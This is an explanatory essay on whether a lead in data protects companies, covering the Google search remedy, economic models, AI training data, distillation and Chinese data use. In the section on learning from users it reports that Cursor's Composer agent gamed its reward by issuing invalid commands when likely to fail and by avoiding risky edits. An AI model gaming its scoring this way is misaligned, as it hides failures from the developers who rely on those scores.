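| Chrome asks people to choose a search engine when they install it | Rises by 1.3 points |
| Bing is the default on every browser | Rises by 39 points |
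| Bing is the default on every browser, and people choose later | Rises by 15 points |
| Bing receives Google's search results and click data | Hardly changes |

Making Bing the default everywhere would have the largest effect, but it would leave many people with a search engine they like less, at a cost of $73 per person a year in the model. Letting people choose after they have tried Bing would avoid almost all of that cost.

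Allcott and colleagues call the part on data "more speculative than the rest of our findings", because it needs strong assumptions. They studied search only on desktop computers, and their participants were richer and better educated than the average American. Microsoft supplied the Bing data, and three of the five economists used to work at Microsoft Research. A fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, has been a litigation consultant for Google. Gentzkow and Hunt Allcott have also filed a brief in the appeal, and their co-author Tobias Salz belongs to a separate group that filed its own.

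### Better results without more users

Data made Cliqz much better at most of the searches in its sample, yet Google's entire log would barely help Bing, probably because Cliqz had very little data and Bing has a lot. Mehta noted that even a small amount of data can make a meaningful difference to a search engine with little scale. Bing passed that stage years ago. A focus on rare queries doesn't explain the difference, because Allcott and colleagues' estimate is also for queries that Bing had not seen before.

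A gain of 1.3 percentage points, or one more click in every 77 searches, is also very hard to notice. Somebody who makes ten such searches a day would get about one extra useful result a week, and only if they already used Bing. If people barely react when the results are in reverse order, they won't change search engines for a gain this small.

Data can therefore matter a lot for building a decent search engine but do little to help it take users from Google. This weakens the case that data alone entrenched Google against Bing, but it is less informative about companies that never got started. Allcott and colleagues' model includes only two search engines, so it can't show whether a new one would enter the market if it could buy good data on rare queries. Mehta found that investors regarded search as a "no fly zone", partly because a newcomer had no way to get enough users and data.

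A two-month experiment may also miss slower effects. Years of slightly worse answers could hurt a company's reputation, and Google's good reputation may be why so many people underestimate Bing. The judge traced part of Google's advantage in both quality and brand to the default agreements.

### What Google must share

Mehta set out the remedy in September 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Google may no longer sign exclusive deals for its search engine, its browser Chrome or its AI assistants. It must also give "qualified competitors" two kinds of data:

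- **Index data.** Competitors get a single snapshot of certain information about the pages in Google's index, to help them build their own.
- **User data.** Google must hand over certain records of searches and of what people did with the results, including data behind Glue and RankEmbed.

Google doesn't have to share its algorithms or data that is largely the product of its own engineering, and competitors must pay for what they receive. Google must also supply them with search results and text advertisements for five years. A competitor can use Google's results for at most 40% of its queries in the first year, and the limit falls after that. The judge wanted competitors to build their own search engines in the meantime, which is sensible if Lei and colleagues are right that borrowing from the leader slows a company's progress.

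The government had also asked for Google's advertising data. Mehta refused because the government hadn't offered enough evidence that sharing it would increase competition in search advertising. He also refused to make Google sell Chrome. Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions, and he found the link between those restrictions and Google's dominance too weak to justify a sale.

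Makers of AI chatbots can qualify, although chatbots hardly featured in the 2023 trial. By the 2025 remedy hearings, tens of millions of people were using them to look things up. Mehta regarded them as a possible threat to Google's dominance and wanted to stop Google from using the same tactics against them. A second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the final judgment in December, limits this to makers of products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics, so the maker of an AI photo editor wouldn't qualify.

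To qualify, a company must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest in competing with Google. It has to prove this again every year. The judge named Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI as companies that should have no difficulty qualifying.

### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. Google says it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, and that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best experience. It also objects to sharing data with AI companies such as OpenAI. In Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026), Google warns that it could never recover trade secrets it had handed over, even if it won its appeal.

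The government accepts the ruling on Chrome but wants the appeals court to reconsider Mehta's refusal to ban Google from paying for defaults. Mehta feared that a ban would harm browser developers and phone makers that depend on the money. The Department of Justice replies that Google can now use its monopoly profits to keep outbidding everyone else. This argument is more about money than data, and Allcott and colleagues' results also suggest that defaults matter more than data.

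Google asked Judge Mehta to pause the sharing of its data and search results during the appeal. He refused on 7 May 2026 because sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it would do (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). Google can ask again once a competitor is ready to receive data (Perlman, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*, 2026). Three weeks later, the two sides were still arguing over who could see applicants' confidential business plans. Mehta settled that dispute in an order (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Order*, 2026).

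The obligation to share was therefore in force, but the practical arrangements were unfinished. The government's brief of 21 October still described the benefits of sharing in the future tense. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, both sides asked for the appeal to be heard as early as 9 December 2026. The court had not set a date when the government filed its brief.

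### The European version

The European Union requires Google to share search data without first having to prove that Google broke competition law. Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act gives other search engines the right to request data on rankings, queries, clicks and views. This covers both free and paid results, so it includes some of the advertising data that Mehta left out. The requirement has no fixed end date, unlike the American judgment, which lasts six years.

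Like the American remedy, the European one is open to makers of AI chatbots. But the privacy rules in the Commission's July 2026 decision make Google drop queries with rare words, which could remove much of the data a small search engine needs. Cliqz's gains from more data came on rare queries, and many queries are rare because they contain an unusual word, such as the name of a village or a drug. Others are unusual combinations of ordinary words, like "knee pain after kneeling on gravel", and could survive the filter. How much the European data helps a newcomer will depend partly on how many rare queries contain only ordinary words.

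## When does a company's lead in data last?

Google's lead over Bing seems to come more from defaults and habit than from its search logs. A lead in data may be worth more in other markets, because the strength of the data feedback loop can vary greatly between markets.

Suppose a navigation app gains 10% more drivers. Their reports of traffic jams make the app's arrival times more accurate, which attracts another 1%. Those drivers attract another 0.1%, and the app eventually ends up with about 11% more drivers, so the loop has added little to the original gain. But if the first 10% attracts another 12%, the 12% attracts about 14%, and the app keeps pulling ahead until there are no more drivers to attract.

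The loop is this strong only if every step works. Drivers must produce data that the company can keep to itself. The data must still improve the product at the company's current size. Drivers must notice the improvement and be willing to switch for it, and rivals must not be improving just as fast. In web search, the loop fails mostly because users don't notice improvements or don't switch for them.

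### Learning from everyone or about one person

Google Maps learns across users, so when phones slow down on a bridge, other drivers get better routes. Google's Nest thermostat learns mostly about one household, and that household's heating preferences don't help it serve the neighbours. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) analyses these two kinds of learning separately.

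Learning across users improves a product even for people who have never used it. Learning about one user makes switching harder over time, because a customer who leaves a smart thermostat company, for example, has to train a new thermostat from scratch. It does not tie first-time buyers to the company. Pandora, the first big music-streaming company, tailored its stations to each listener but learned little across listeners, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Data collection itself won't turn you into Spotify* (2020). Spotify later overtook Pandora.

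In Hagiu and Wright's model, two companies compete on price, year after year. Company $i$'s product is worth

$$s_i + f_i(N_i)$$

to a customer, where $s_i$ is its quality without any data and $N_i$ is the number of years in which the company has won the market. The learning function $f_i$ rises with $N_i$ until the company has learned all it can.

Suppose an incumbent has finished learning and its product is worth $10 a year. An entrant starts with no data but can eventually do more with it, so its product would be worth $7 in the first year, $9 in the second and $12 from then on. If the incumbent cuts its price to cost, the entrant must sell at $3 below cost in the first year and $1 below in the second. From the third year on, it can charge $2 above cost. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the entrant loses $3.90 to earn later profits worth $16.20. If a dollar next year is worth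 only 50 cents today, it would lose $3.50 to earn profits worth $1, and the incumbent is safe. So a head start in data protects a company from entrants that can't learn as much or can't afford to lose money for long enough.

Entrants face an extra problem if a product learns both from each user and from all its users together. People know that switching will become harder once a service has learned their preferences, so they want to choose the one that will learn most from everybody else. They therefore have to guess what everybody else will choose, and a company can win simply because people expect it to. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from this in search, even though trying Bing is free.

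### When one company takes the whole market

*Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) reaches a bleaker result for entrants. In the paper's model, two firms repeatedly decide how much to spend on improving quality, and user data makes each improvement cheaper. From almost any starting difference in quality, one firm ends up with nearly the whole market and keeps it. The smaller firm stops investing because the leader could match any improvement at a lower cost. The leader then has little reason to invest either. Hiring away the leader's best engineers wouldn't save the smaller firm, because the user data would stay with the leader.

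Prüfer and Schottmüller point out that this result depends on quality having no upper limit. With a limit, the leader would slow down as it got close, and the smaller firm could catch up. The quality of predictions does have a limit, but a company might avoid it by using its data to develop new features. It might also move into what the two economists call a connected market, where the same data improves a different product. For example, a maps company could use driving records to price car insurance, so a monopoly in maps could lead to one in insurance.

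Even a short head start can decide the outcome if customers are sensitive enough to quality. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (Aridor, Liu and colleagues, 2019) simulates two firms competing for 2,000 customers. Each firm offers each of its customers one of ten versions of its service and learns from whether the customer is satisfied. Customers choose the firm whose last 100 customers were more satisfied on average.

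In some runs, one firm served 200 customers before the other arrived. In others, the early firm kept only its data or only its reputation from that head start, to separate their effects. The table gives the late entrant's market share when both firms used the same learning method.

| Learning method | No head start | Data only | Reputation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always offer the version that looks best so far | 50% | 33% | 33% | 30% |
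| The same, but try a random version 5% of the time | 50% | 29% | 30% | 25% |
| Try versions in proportion to their chance of being best | 50% | 1% | 2% | 0.3% |

When two firms compete in the simulation, a small lead in data wins the next few customers, and their data makes the lead bigger. In one set of runs where neither firm had a head start, all customers chose the same firm after the first 55, on average. Earlier studies had found that a little extra data hardly matters, but they looked at learning without competition.

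In Aridor and colleagues' simulation, the incumbent had 11 times as much data as the entrant, because each firm otherwise began with only 20 practice customers. They call this advantage small, and it is small compared with the 2,000 customers the firms compete for. The simulated customers also all leave for a firm whose average is even very slightly better. In one match without a head start, a firm whose algorithm was better but slower to start working well won 29% of the market. When 10% of customers picked a firm at random, it won 43%. Real people barely reacted when Bing's results were in reverse order, so they give a struggling firm much more time to improve.

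### How much better a newcomer has to be

Search engines and chatbots are often free, so an entrant can't win users by charging less. Halaburda, Markovich and Yehezkel (2026), in *When does quality beat data?*, work out how much better its product has to be. The incumbent's basic quality is 1 and the entrant's is $v$, which is higher. The incumbent starts with a stock of data $D_0$, where 1 is the amount that the whole market produces in one period. A share $\gamma$ of the data's value survives from each period to the next. Finally, $\theta$ measures how much people's tastes differ, and $\beta$ how much they benefit from data. The entrant gains ground if $\beta$ is below

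$$\bar\beta = \frac{v-1}{D_0} + \theta(1-\gamma),$$

and otherwise the incumbent does.

When $v = 1.1$, $D_0 = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\theta = 1$, the threshold is 0.7. If $\beta$ is 0.6, the entrant gets 44% of users in the first period, then 48%, 54%, 62% and 71%, and eventually all of them. If $\beta$ is 0.8, it gets 25% in the first period and none after that. A modest difference in how useful data is can therefore reverse the outcome. A company may also be losing its market while it still has most of the users, as the incumbent does in the first two periods when $\beta$ is 0.6.

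The entrant does better when data loses its value quickly. If 80% of the data's value survived each period instead of half, the threshold would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and the entrant would lose in both cases. The entrant also does better when people's tastes differ, because some people prefer its style and keep supplying it with data while it is small.

Halaburda and colleagues also compare two kinds of data-sharing mandate. If the incumbent has to hand over its old records once, the better product eventually takes the whole market. If both companies have to share all their data in every period, having more users no longer brings an advantage in data. In the example, the companies then split the market 55 to 45, and people who prefer the weaker product can keep using it. The economists describe the second policy as extreme and perhaps impractical, and their model leaves out any loss of privacy.

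### Facebook's friends and Tesla's cars

Facebook once seemed impossible to dislodge. In December 2020, the FTC sued its owner, Meta, alleging that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in "personal social networking", partly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, he found that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, regardless of whether it had one when it bought the two companies.

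TikTok was central to the ruling in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, in which Boasberg wrote that the wall between social networking and social media "has since broken down". He relied partly on evidence that users moved between Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube when an app became unavailable, for example during outages or after India banned TikTok (evidence listed in Kellogg Hansen, 2025). According to Steptoe's *Musings on Meta*, counting TikTok as a competitor was enough to defeat the FTC's case, even without counting YouTube.

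A lead in data can lose much of its value when the product changes and needs different data. Meta had spent years recording who people's friends were, but TikTok didn't need those records because it recommended videos based on what people watched. Meta's apps have since moved toward the same approach. Meta says friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

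The case is weaker evidence about data than it may seem. Boasberg was deciding which apps compete with Meta's today, and he didn't measure what Meta's data was worth. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, already had its own recommendation technology and plenty of money. Meta had dealt with two earlier challengers by buying them. The FTC has appealed, and in October 2026 was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026)).

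Self-driving cars should be a better market for a company with a lot of data, because rare situations matter so much. By 2020, Tesla had built more than a million cars, many of which could send back recordings from the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had several hundred. Yet Waymo was first to open a driverless taxi service to the public, in Phoenix in October 2020. Tesla began its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, though, because Waymo's cars also use laser sensors and detailed maps, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras.

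### The dispute over policy

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor at Oxford, argues in an article for the IMF (2025) that AI is strengthening the feedback loop. His best example is Google's spellchecker, which learned from the typing errors of billions of users when no competitor had anything similar. He thinks that breaking up a company like Meta would only let another platform take its place, so governments should make companies share their data. As a precedent, he cites a 1950s settlement that made the American telephone company AT&T license its transistor patents for free, which helped start-ups create the chip industry. But a transistor design doesn't become outdated as search logs do, so a single release of data would help competitors less.

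In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) objects to studying one market at a time. She works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. She writes that Google has more than 500 million users on each of 15 platforms and can use data from one to improve another. It trains AI models on YouTube videos and uses the models to improve search, while telling other companies that training on those videos breaks YouTube's rules. In reply to sceptics who cite Hagiu and Wright, she argues that dominance is more likely when a product learns both across users and about each user. This fits Hagiu and Wright's own model. Radsch offers a framework and examples, but doesn't estimate how much Google's products gain from being combined.

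In 2019, Germany's competition authority acted on a similar concern when it barred Facebook from combining people's Facebook data with their data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites unless they freely agreed. Facebook challenged the order, and in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) the EU Court of Justice held that a competition authority may consider breaches of data-protection law when deciding whether a company has abused its dominance. The court also described access to personal data as a significant part of competition between digital companies, but it didn't have to work out how many users or advertisers Facebook had gained by combining the data.

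The sceptics' best evidence is that companies with less data have often won. *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (Manne and Auer, 2024) points out that Google overtook Yahoo, TikTok took on Instagram, and Uber challenged taxi companies without any customer data. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (Abbott and Marar, 2026) adds the example of ChatGPT, which had 61% of the chatbot market in December 2025, against 15% for Google's Gemini. Both papers conclude that better algorithms and products matter more than data. Abbott and Marar, who work at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, also note that newcomers can buy much of the data they need.

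These examples show that a lead in data can be beaten. They are less useful for judging how often it protects a company, because nobody has counted the entrants that failed or never started. Most of the winners also offered something new rather than a better version of the leader's product. ChatGPT now collects data from more users than its rivals do, so the loop may start to help it.

*The Empty Promise of Data Moats* (Casado and Lauten, 2019) makes an older version of the sceptical case. Casado and Lauten worked at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that makes money when start-ups succeed. They argued that new data gets more expensive to find as a collection grows, while each addition is worth less. In their main example, a customer-service chatbot could never handle more than about 40% of questions, however many it collected. Language models have since made that limit obsolete,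 which partly supports their argument because the improvement came from a better method rather than more of the same data.

The two sides also disagree about whether mandatory data sharing would discourage investment. Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, warns that companies will spend less on collecting and cleaning data if they have to give it away. Prüfer and Schottmüller find that a dominant firm's incentive to innovate does not fall, mainly because it had little reason to innovate before. Hagiu and Wright find that companies that expect to share their data may offer customers worse deals early on, when they would otherwise be competing for the lead. Both effects could be real, in which case a mandate would do the least harm in a market that one company already dominates and the most in a new market where several are still competing.

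### What makes a lead last

Casado and Lauten name exceptions to their argument, including the credit-reporting companies Equifax and Experian. These companies collect records of who has repaid their debts and sell reports to lenders. Their business has nearly every feature that helps a lead in data last.

Credit bureaus learn across customers, because what one lender reports about a borrower is useful to every other lender. Lenders notice inaccurate reports because they lose money on the loans. A newcomer can't recreate ten years of repayment records, and lenders have little reason to send their records to a bureau that hardly anyone uses. Old records also stay useful for years. Lenders still want to know much the same things about a borrower as they did decades ago, so no new competitor has made the old files less relevant, as TikTok did with older social networks' data.

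Equifax and Experian share the American credit reporting market with TransUnion, which holds similar files on most of the same people. A newcomer would struggle to challenge any of the three, but none has a large enough data advantage to drive out the other two.

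## Does holding more data produce more capable AI?

Repayment records help a lender judge borrowers, but they would do little to improve a chatbot's mathematics or programming. General-purpose AI models learn mostly from text, code and practice tasks, and most stores of behavioural and geospatial data contain very little of these.

### What goes into a frontier model

Developers train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text, such as well-written code. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person grades the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to act in the ways that succeeded.

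| Material | What a model learns from it | Does a big holder of behavioural or geospatial data already have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Language, facts and a good deal of reasoning | Yes, but so do its rivals |
| Licensed and expert-made material | Specialised knowledge that isn't online | Usually not |
| Graded tasks | How to complete long jobs correctly | Rarely, because few of its records contain a task and a way to check the answer |
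| People's interactions with AI tools | What users want and where the model fails | Only if it runs a popular AI product |
| Synthetic data | Extra practice | No, but anyone with a good model can generate it |

Search logs are plentiful but not very useful for making AI more capable. In *A Stargate for Data* (2026), the AI researcher Will Depue estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text. If a typical search contains four tokens, Google's 5 trillion searches a year come to 20 trillion tokens, or a fifteenth of that total. But a model trained on queries like "knee pain at night" learns what people ask about knees without learning what causes the pain. Google can also see which page people clicked on, but its rivals can read that page too. A phone's location history is even less useful for teaching a model to write or reason.

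Some platforms have better training material, such as the videos on YouTube or the code on Microsoft's GitHub. Much of this is public, though, so they can't easily stop others from training on it.

### OpenAI's head start

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and led the field for some time afterwards. The company had no search engine, social network or phone operating system, while Google and Meta had years of records on billions of people. OpenAI's lead suggests that a company didn't need such records to build the best model.

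Meta took a long time to respond. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored models on a composite of four tests, where 100 is the best result in each period. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9. Meta closed that gap in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, but it didn't stay near the front of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The timeline of important open-weight models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists no Meta model between July 2024 and August 2026.

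Google had caught up with OpenAI by October 2026, when the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 points each (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But both trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, which scored 55. Neither Anthropic nor Moonshot has a search engine or social network nearly as large as Google's or Meta's.

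So a company can reach the frontier without a large store of behavioural data. It's harder to say whether such a store helps. Google also has its own chips, a great deal of money and many of the world's best AI researchers, any of which could explain its recovery. Law and public opinion may also stop a company from training on people's private messages or searches, in which case we can learn little from its models about what those records could do.

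OpenAI did use some special data. It paid people to rate its models' answers, and this human feedback gave ChatGPT its friendly manner. OpenAI had this data made for the purpose, and there was far less of it than there is in Google's logs.

### The case for private data

Depue expects data to matter more from now on. He thinks frontier models have seemed so alike because their developers trained them on much the same internet data, and that this supply is running out. The remaining data is in private archives or in people's heads. For example, an accountant may know which client's invoices always need checking twice but have never written it down.

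Laboratories have to license this material or pay experts to produce it. They already buy roughly $7 billion of data a year from vendors, and Depue expects spending to pass $100 billion a year by 2030. Spending would have to almost double every year to reach that level, although the $7 billion leaves out what laboratories spend collecting data themselves.

He thinks this will give some laboratories a lasting advantage, because rivals can buy the same chips but not the same private data. He credits OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity largely to focused data collection by dedicated teams. That is plausible, but he gives no comparison that separates the effect of the data from that of the teams' skill or computing power.

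Depue also responds to the point about diminishing returns. If a model can do 99% of a job, a person still has to check everything and do the rest. A dataset that supplies the last 1% could be worth more than all the earlier ones because it removes the need for that person. Each new dataset may therefore earn more money even as it improves accuracy by less, which is consistent with the flattening learning curves described earlier.

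Even if Depue is right, today's holders of behavioural data may not be the ones who benefit. Location records can show that an accountant was in the office until nine, but not how they did the accounts. The more valuable records belong to hospitals, banks, law firms and other organisations whose files contain the work itself. One reader replied to Depue that these organisations have good reason not to share their files, because they would give away what sets them apart. A laboratory that pays experts to write new material needs money more than it needs a large existing collection of data.

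### How other laboratories catch up

A laboratory can get some of the benefit of a rival's private data without seeing it, by training its own model on the outputs of the rival's model. This is called distillation. For example, the laboratory might send the rival's model a million questions, save the answers, and train its own model to give similar ones.

Distillation is one of the main objections to Depue's view. From the New World's *Why You're Wrong About AI Data* points out that every major laboratory soon copied ChatGPT's assistant style. Some of this copying can be accidental, because people post ChatGPT's answers online and other developers then train on them. The article argues that the first successful AI model makes the second easier to build, unlike Facebook, whose existence made it harder to build another Facebook.

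Laboratories take deliberate copying seriously. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged that Moonshot carried out "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Anthropic's Fable model, according to Forkast. Anthropic had also publicly accused Moonshot.

Distillation may not transfer every capability. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes found that Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro, was far behind the leading American models at cyberattacks. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. That would make sense if the American models refused most requests for such attacks, because a developer copying a model can learn only from the answers it receives. A leading developer can also limit distillation by restricting who uses its model or by keeping its best model private.

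Synthetic data is another substitute. Training on a model's unchecked output can make the next model worse, but checking the output first helps a lot. For example, a developer can delete one feature from a working program, ask a model to rebuild it, run the program's tests, and train on the attempts that pass. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an earlier Moonshot model, describes learning from this kind of interaction as a way past the limits of human-written text.

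This works best where a computer can check the answer. It can't reveal facts that nobody has recorded, such as how a particular hospital actually decides which patient to see next. Depue's argument is therefore stronger for hospital administration than for mathematics.

The gap between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how fast followers catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

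Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on tests with public questions and tests with secret ones. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten on the secret ones, so the public tests may understate the gap.

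These gaps reflect computing power, talent and methods as well as data, so data presumably explains only part of them. But they cover only models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If followers depend on distillation, they could also fall further behind once leaders stop releasing their best models.

### What happened when Moonshot removed data

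Moonshot has reported one of the few direct tests of what a particular kind of data contributes to a frontier model. To limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks before releasing the weights. It cut security-related data from mid-training and security tasks from reinforcement learning, but kept general coding tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Moonshot then tested whether the model could exploit real flaws in software such as the Linux operating system. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

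Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, so the choice of data clearly matters. Yet the released model was still much better than K3 at exploiting flaws. Moonshot hadn't set out to teach hacking at all; the ability grew as it gave the model more training on other things. (The model may also have kept some knowledge of security from pre-training.)

This only partly supports Depue's argument. A laboratory with a private collection of hacking material would have an advantage, but a rival without one could reach most of the same ability through general coding practice. This may not be true of skills that have less in common with public material. Moonshot designed the test itself and reported results only for hacking.

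### Learning from users

Records of how people use AI tools are the closest thing in AI training to a conventional store of behavioural data. A more popular product generates more of these records, so they could contribute to a data feedback loop. Most of the published evidence comes from coding, where it's easy to see whether a user kept what the model wrote.

The company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' behaviour. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor releases a version, collects users' responses, turns them into scores and trains on those. It can release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

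However, user behaviour can be a misleading guide. Cursor originally discarded any attempt that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing an invalid command whenever it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it lost nothing for code it didn't write. Cursor had to change the scoring in both cases.

Cursor has reported a bigger effect for Tab, which suggests the next bit of code as a programmer types. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, a version trained on whether users accepted its suggestions made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the main benefit was that they saw fewer unwanted ones.

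The largest gain comes from Tencent Cloud in China. Dong, Liang and colleagues (*Echo*, 2026) recorded what their model suggested and the code the programmer eventually left in place. They used another AI model to trim this final code to a convenient length, then trained their model to produce it straight away. The acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Results kept improving as they added data, and the model also did better for users outside the company. Some of the gain may come from suggestions being a better length rather than from the model being better at programming.

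There is less evidence for other uses. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. When a user replied with a correction or complaint, the researchers worked out how the model would have answered if it had seen the reply, and trained it toward that answer. The model became better at following instructions without losing other abilities. But the researchers say the field still lacks effective ways to learn from such conversations. That may explain why having the most users hasn't given OpenAI a clear lead.

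A small amount of feedback produces only small gains. In *TellOnce* (2026), coding agents kept notes on a simulated user's feedback from 60 tasks and then tried 49 new ones. Their first-attempt scores rose from 36.4 to 38.2 with one model and from 37.0 to 38.6 with another.

User data may still become a real advantage for closed laboratories. People can run an open-weight model on their own computers, so its developer may never see how they use it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that training on live feedback could help closed laboratories dominate in at least one area. Cursor's history is a reason for doubt, because it built Composer by specialising an open-source model with data from its product (Sequoia Capital, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*). Although Cursor was small, it had the right users and was able to compete with much larger laboratories.

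### China as the "new Saudi Arabia"

China has long seemed to hold more data than any other country. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, told the American radio station WBUR (2018) that "China is going to be the new Saudi Arabia". He argued that the age of AI research had given way to an age of putting AI to use, in which the country with the most data would have the best algorithms.

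Matt Sheehan, then an analyst at the think tank MacroPolo, replied in *Much Ado About Data* (2019) that a country can't simply have "more" data. He compared the two countries on five things:

- **Quantity.** China has more people, but American companies have users all over the world. Facebook had 2.3 billion users and China's WeChat 1.1 billion.
- **Depth.** China was ahead, because its apps recorded more of what people did offline, such as ordering meals and renting bicycles.
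- **Quality.** The United States was ahead, because its records were more accurate and more of them were in a form that computers could read.
- **Diversity.** The United States was mostly ahead, thanks to its varied population and foreign users.
- **Access.** Chinese companies could get far more data from cameras in public places.

Sheehan also warned that reinforcement learning could make user data less important, and chips and researchers more important. That prediction has held up for chatbots and coding agents. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes its latest gains to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks, not to data on Chinese consumers.

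China has tried hard to make use of its data. It was the first country to set up official data markets, and it lets companies count data as an asset on their balance sheets, according to George Washington University's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China’s AI Strategy*. Its best open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American open-weight model, but about three months behind the best closed American models. China's data doesn't seem to have given it a decisive advantage, but a shortage of chips could be hiding a benefit, since the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China.

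Lee's claim holds up better for the uses he was talking about, such as banking, self-driving cars and computer vision. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied China's face-recognition industry, which includes 7,837 firms. Police forces hire some of these firms to analyse video from street cameras. Because data is non-rival, the firms can also use the same footage, or software trained on it, to build products for shops and other customers.

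The economists compared firms whose first police contract came from an area with many cameras per person to firms whose first contract came from an area with few. Both groups had gained money, reputation and official connections from their contracts. Over three years, the firms with access to more footage released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, a 20% increase on their earlier output. The standard error implies a range of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products for this estimate. The same firms also released 2.9 more products for the government, a 52% increase.

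The firms in areas with more cameras were older and had already produced more software. But the two groups had grown at similar rates before the contracts, and adjusting for age, funding and past output hardly changed the result. This is good evidence that government data helped. The footage was exactly what the firms needed for their products, and a private company would have struggled to collect anything similar.

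The study counts products, though, and doesn't measure their accuracy or sales. It also compares Chinese firms only with one another, so it can't show how much the footage helped them against foreign competitors. Sheehan pointed out that software trained on a billion Chinese faces might struggle in Ethiopia or Norway.

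## What did states gain from mass data collection before AI?

China's police put up cameras to watch people, and the new software products were a side effect. Most government data collection has a similar operational purpose, such as finding an enemy's ships, a spy or the organiser of a protest. Governments collected huge amounts of data long before AI could help them read it, so there is some historical evidence of how much power the data gave them.

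### Reading Germany's ciphers

The most successful example is Ultra, the British codename for intelligence from breaking the more important enemy ciphers of the Second World War. Harry Hinsley, a historian who had worked at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, gave two lectures, in 1992 and 1993, on *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*.

Bletchley's main target was Enigma, a machine that scrambled German military radio messages. At one time the Germans ran about 50 separate Enigma systems and changed the settings of each at midnight. The codebreakers built machines called bombes to search for the new settings. They often had the most important ones by breakfast, and could then read the rest of that day's messages as they came in.

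The effect was clearest in the Atlantic. In the four months to the end of June 1941, German submarines sank about 282,000 tons of shipping a month. Bletchley began reading the German navy's Enigma that June, and the British used it to steer convoys around the submarines. Over the next six months, losses averaged 120,000 tons a month. Hinsley cites a calculation that this saved about 350 ships. (Germany had also moved a third of its operational submarines to the Mediterranean, but Hinsley credits that to Ultra too, because it was helping the British sink so many supply ships there.)

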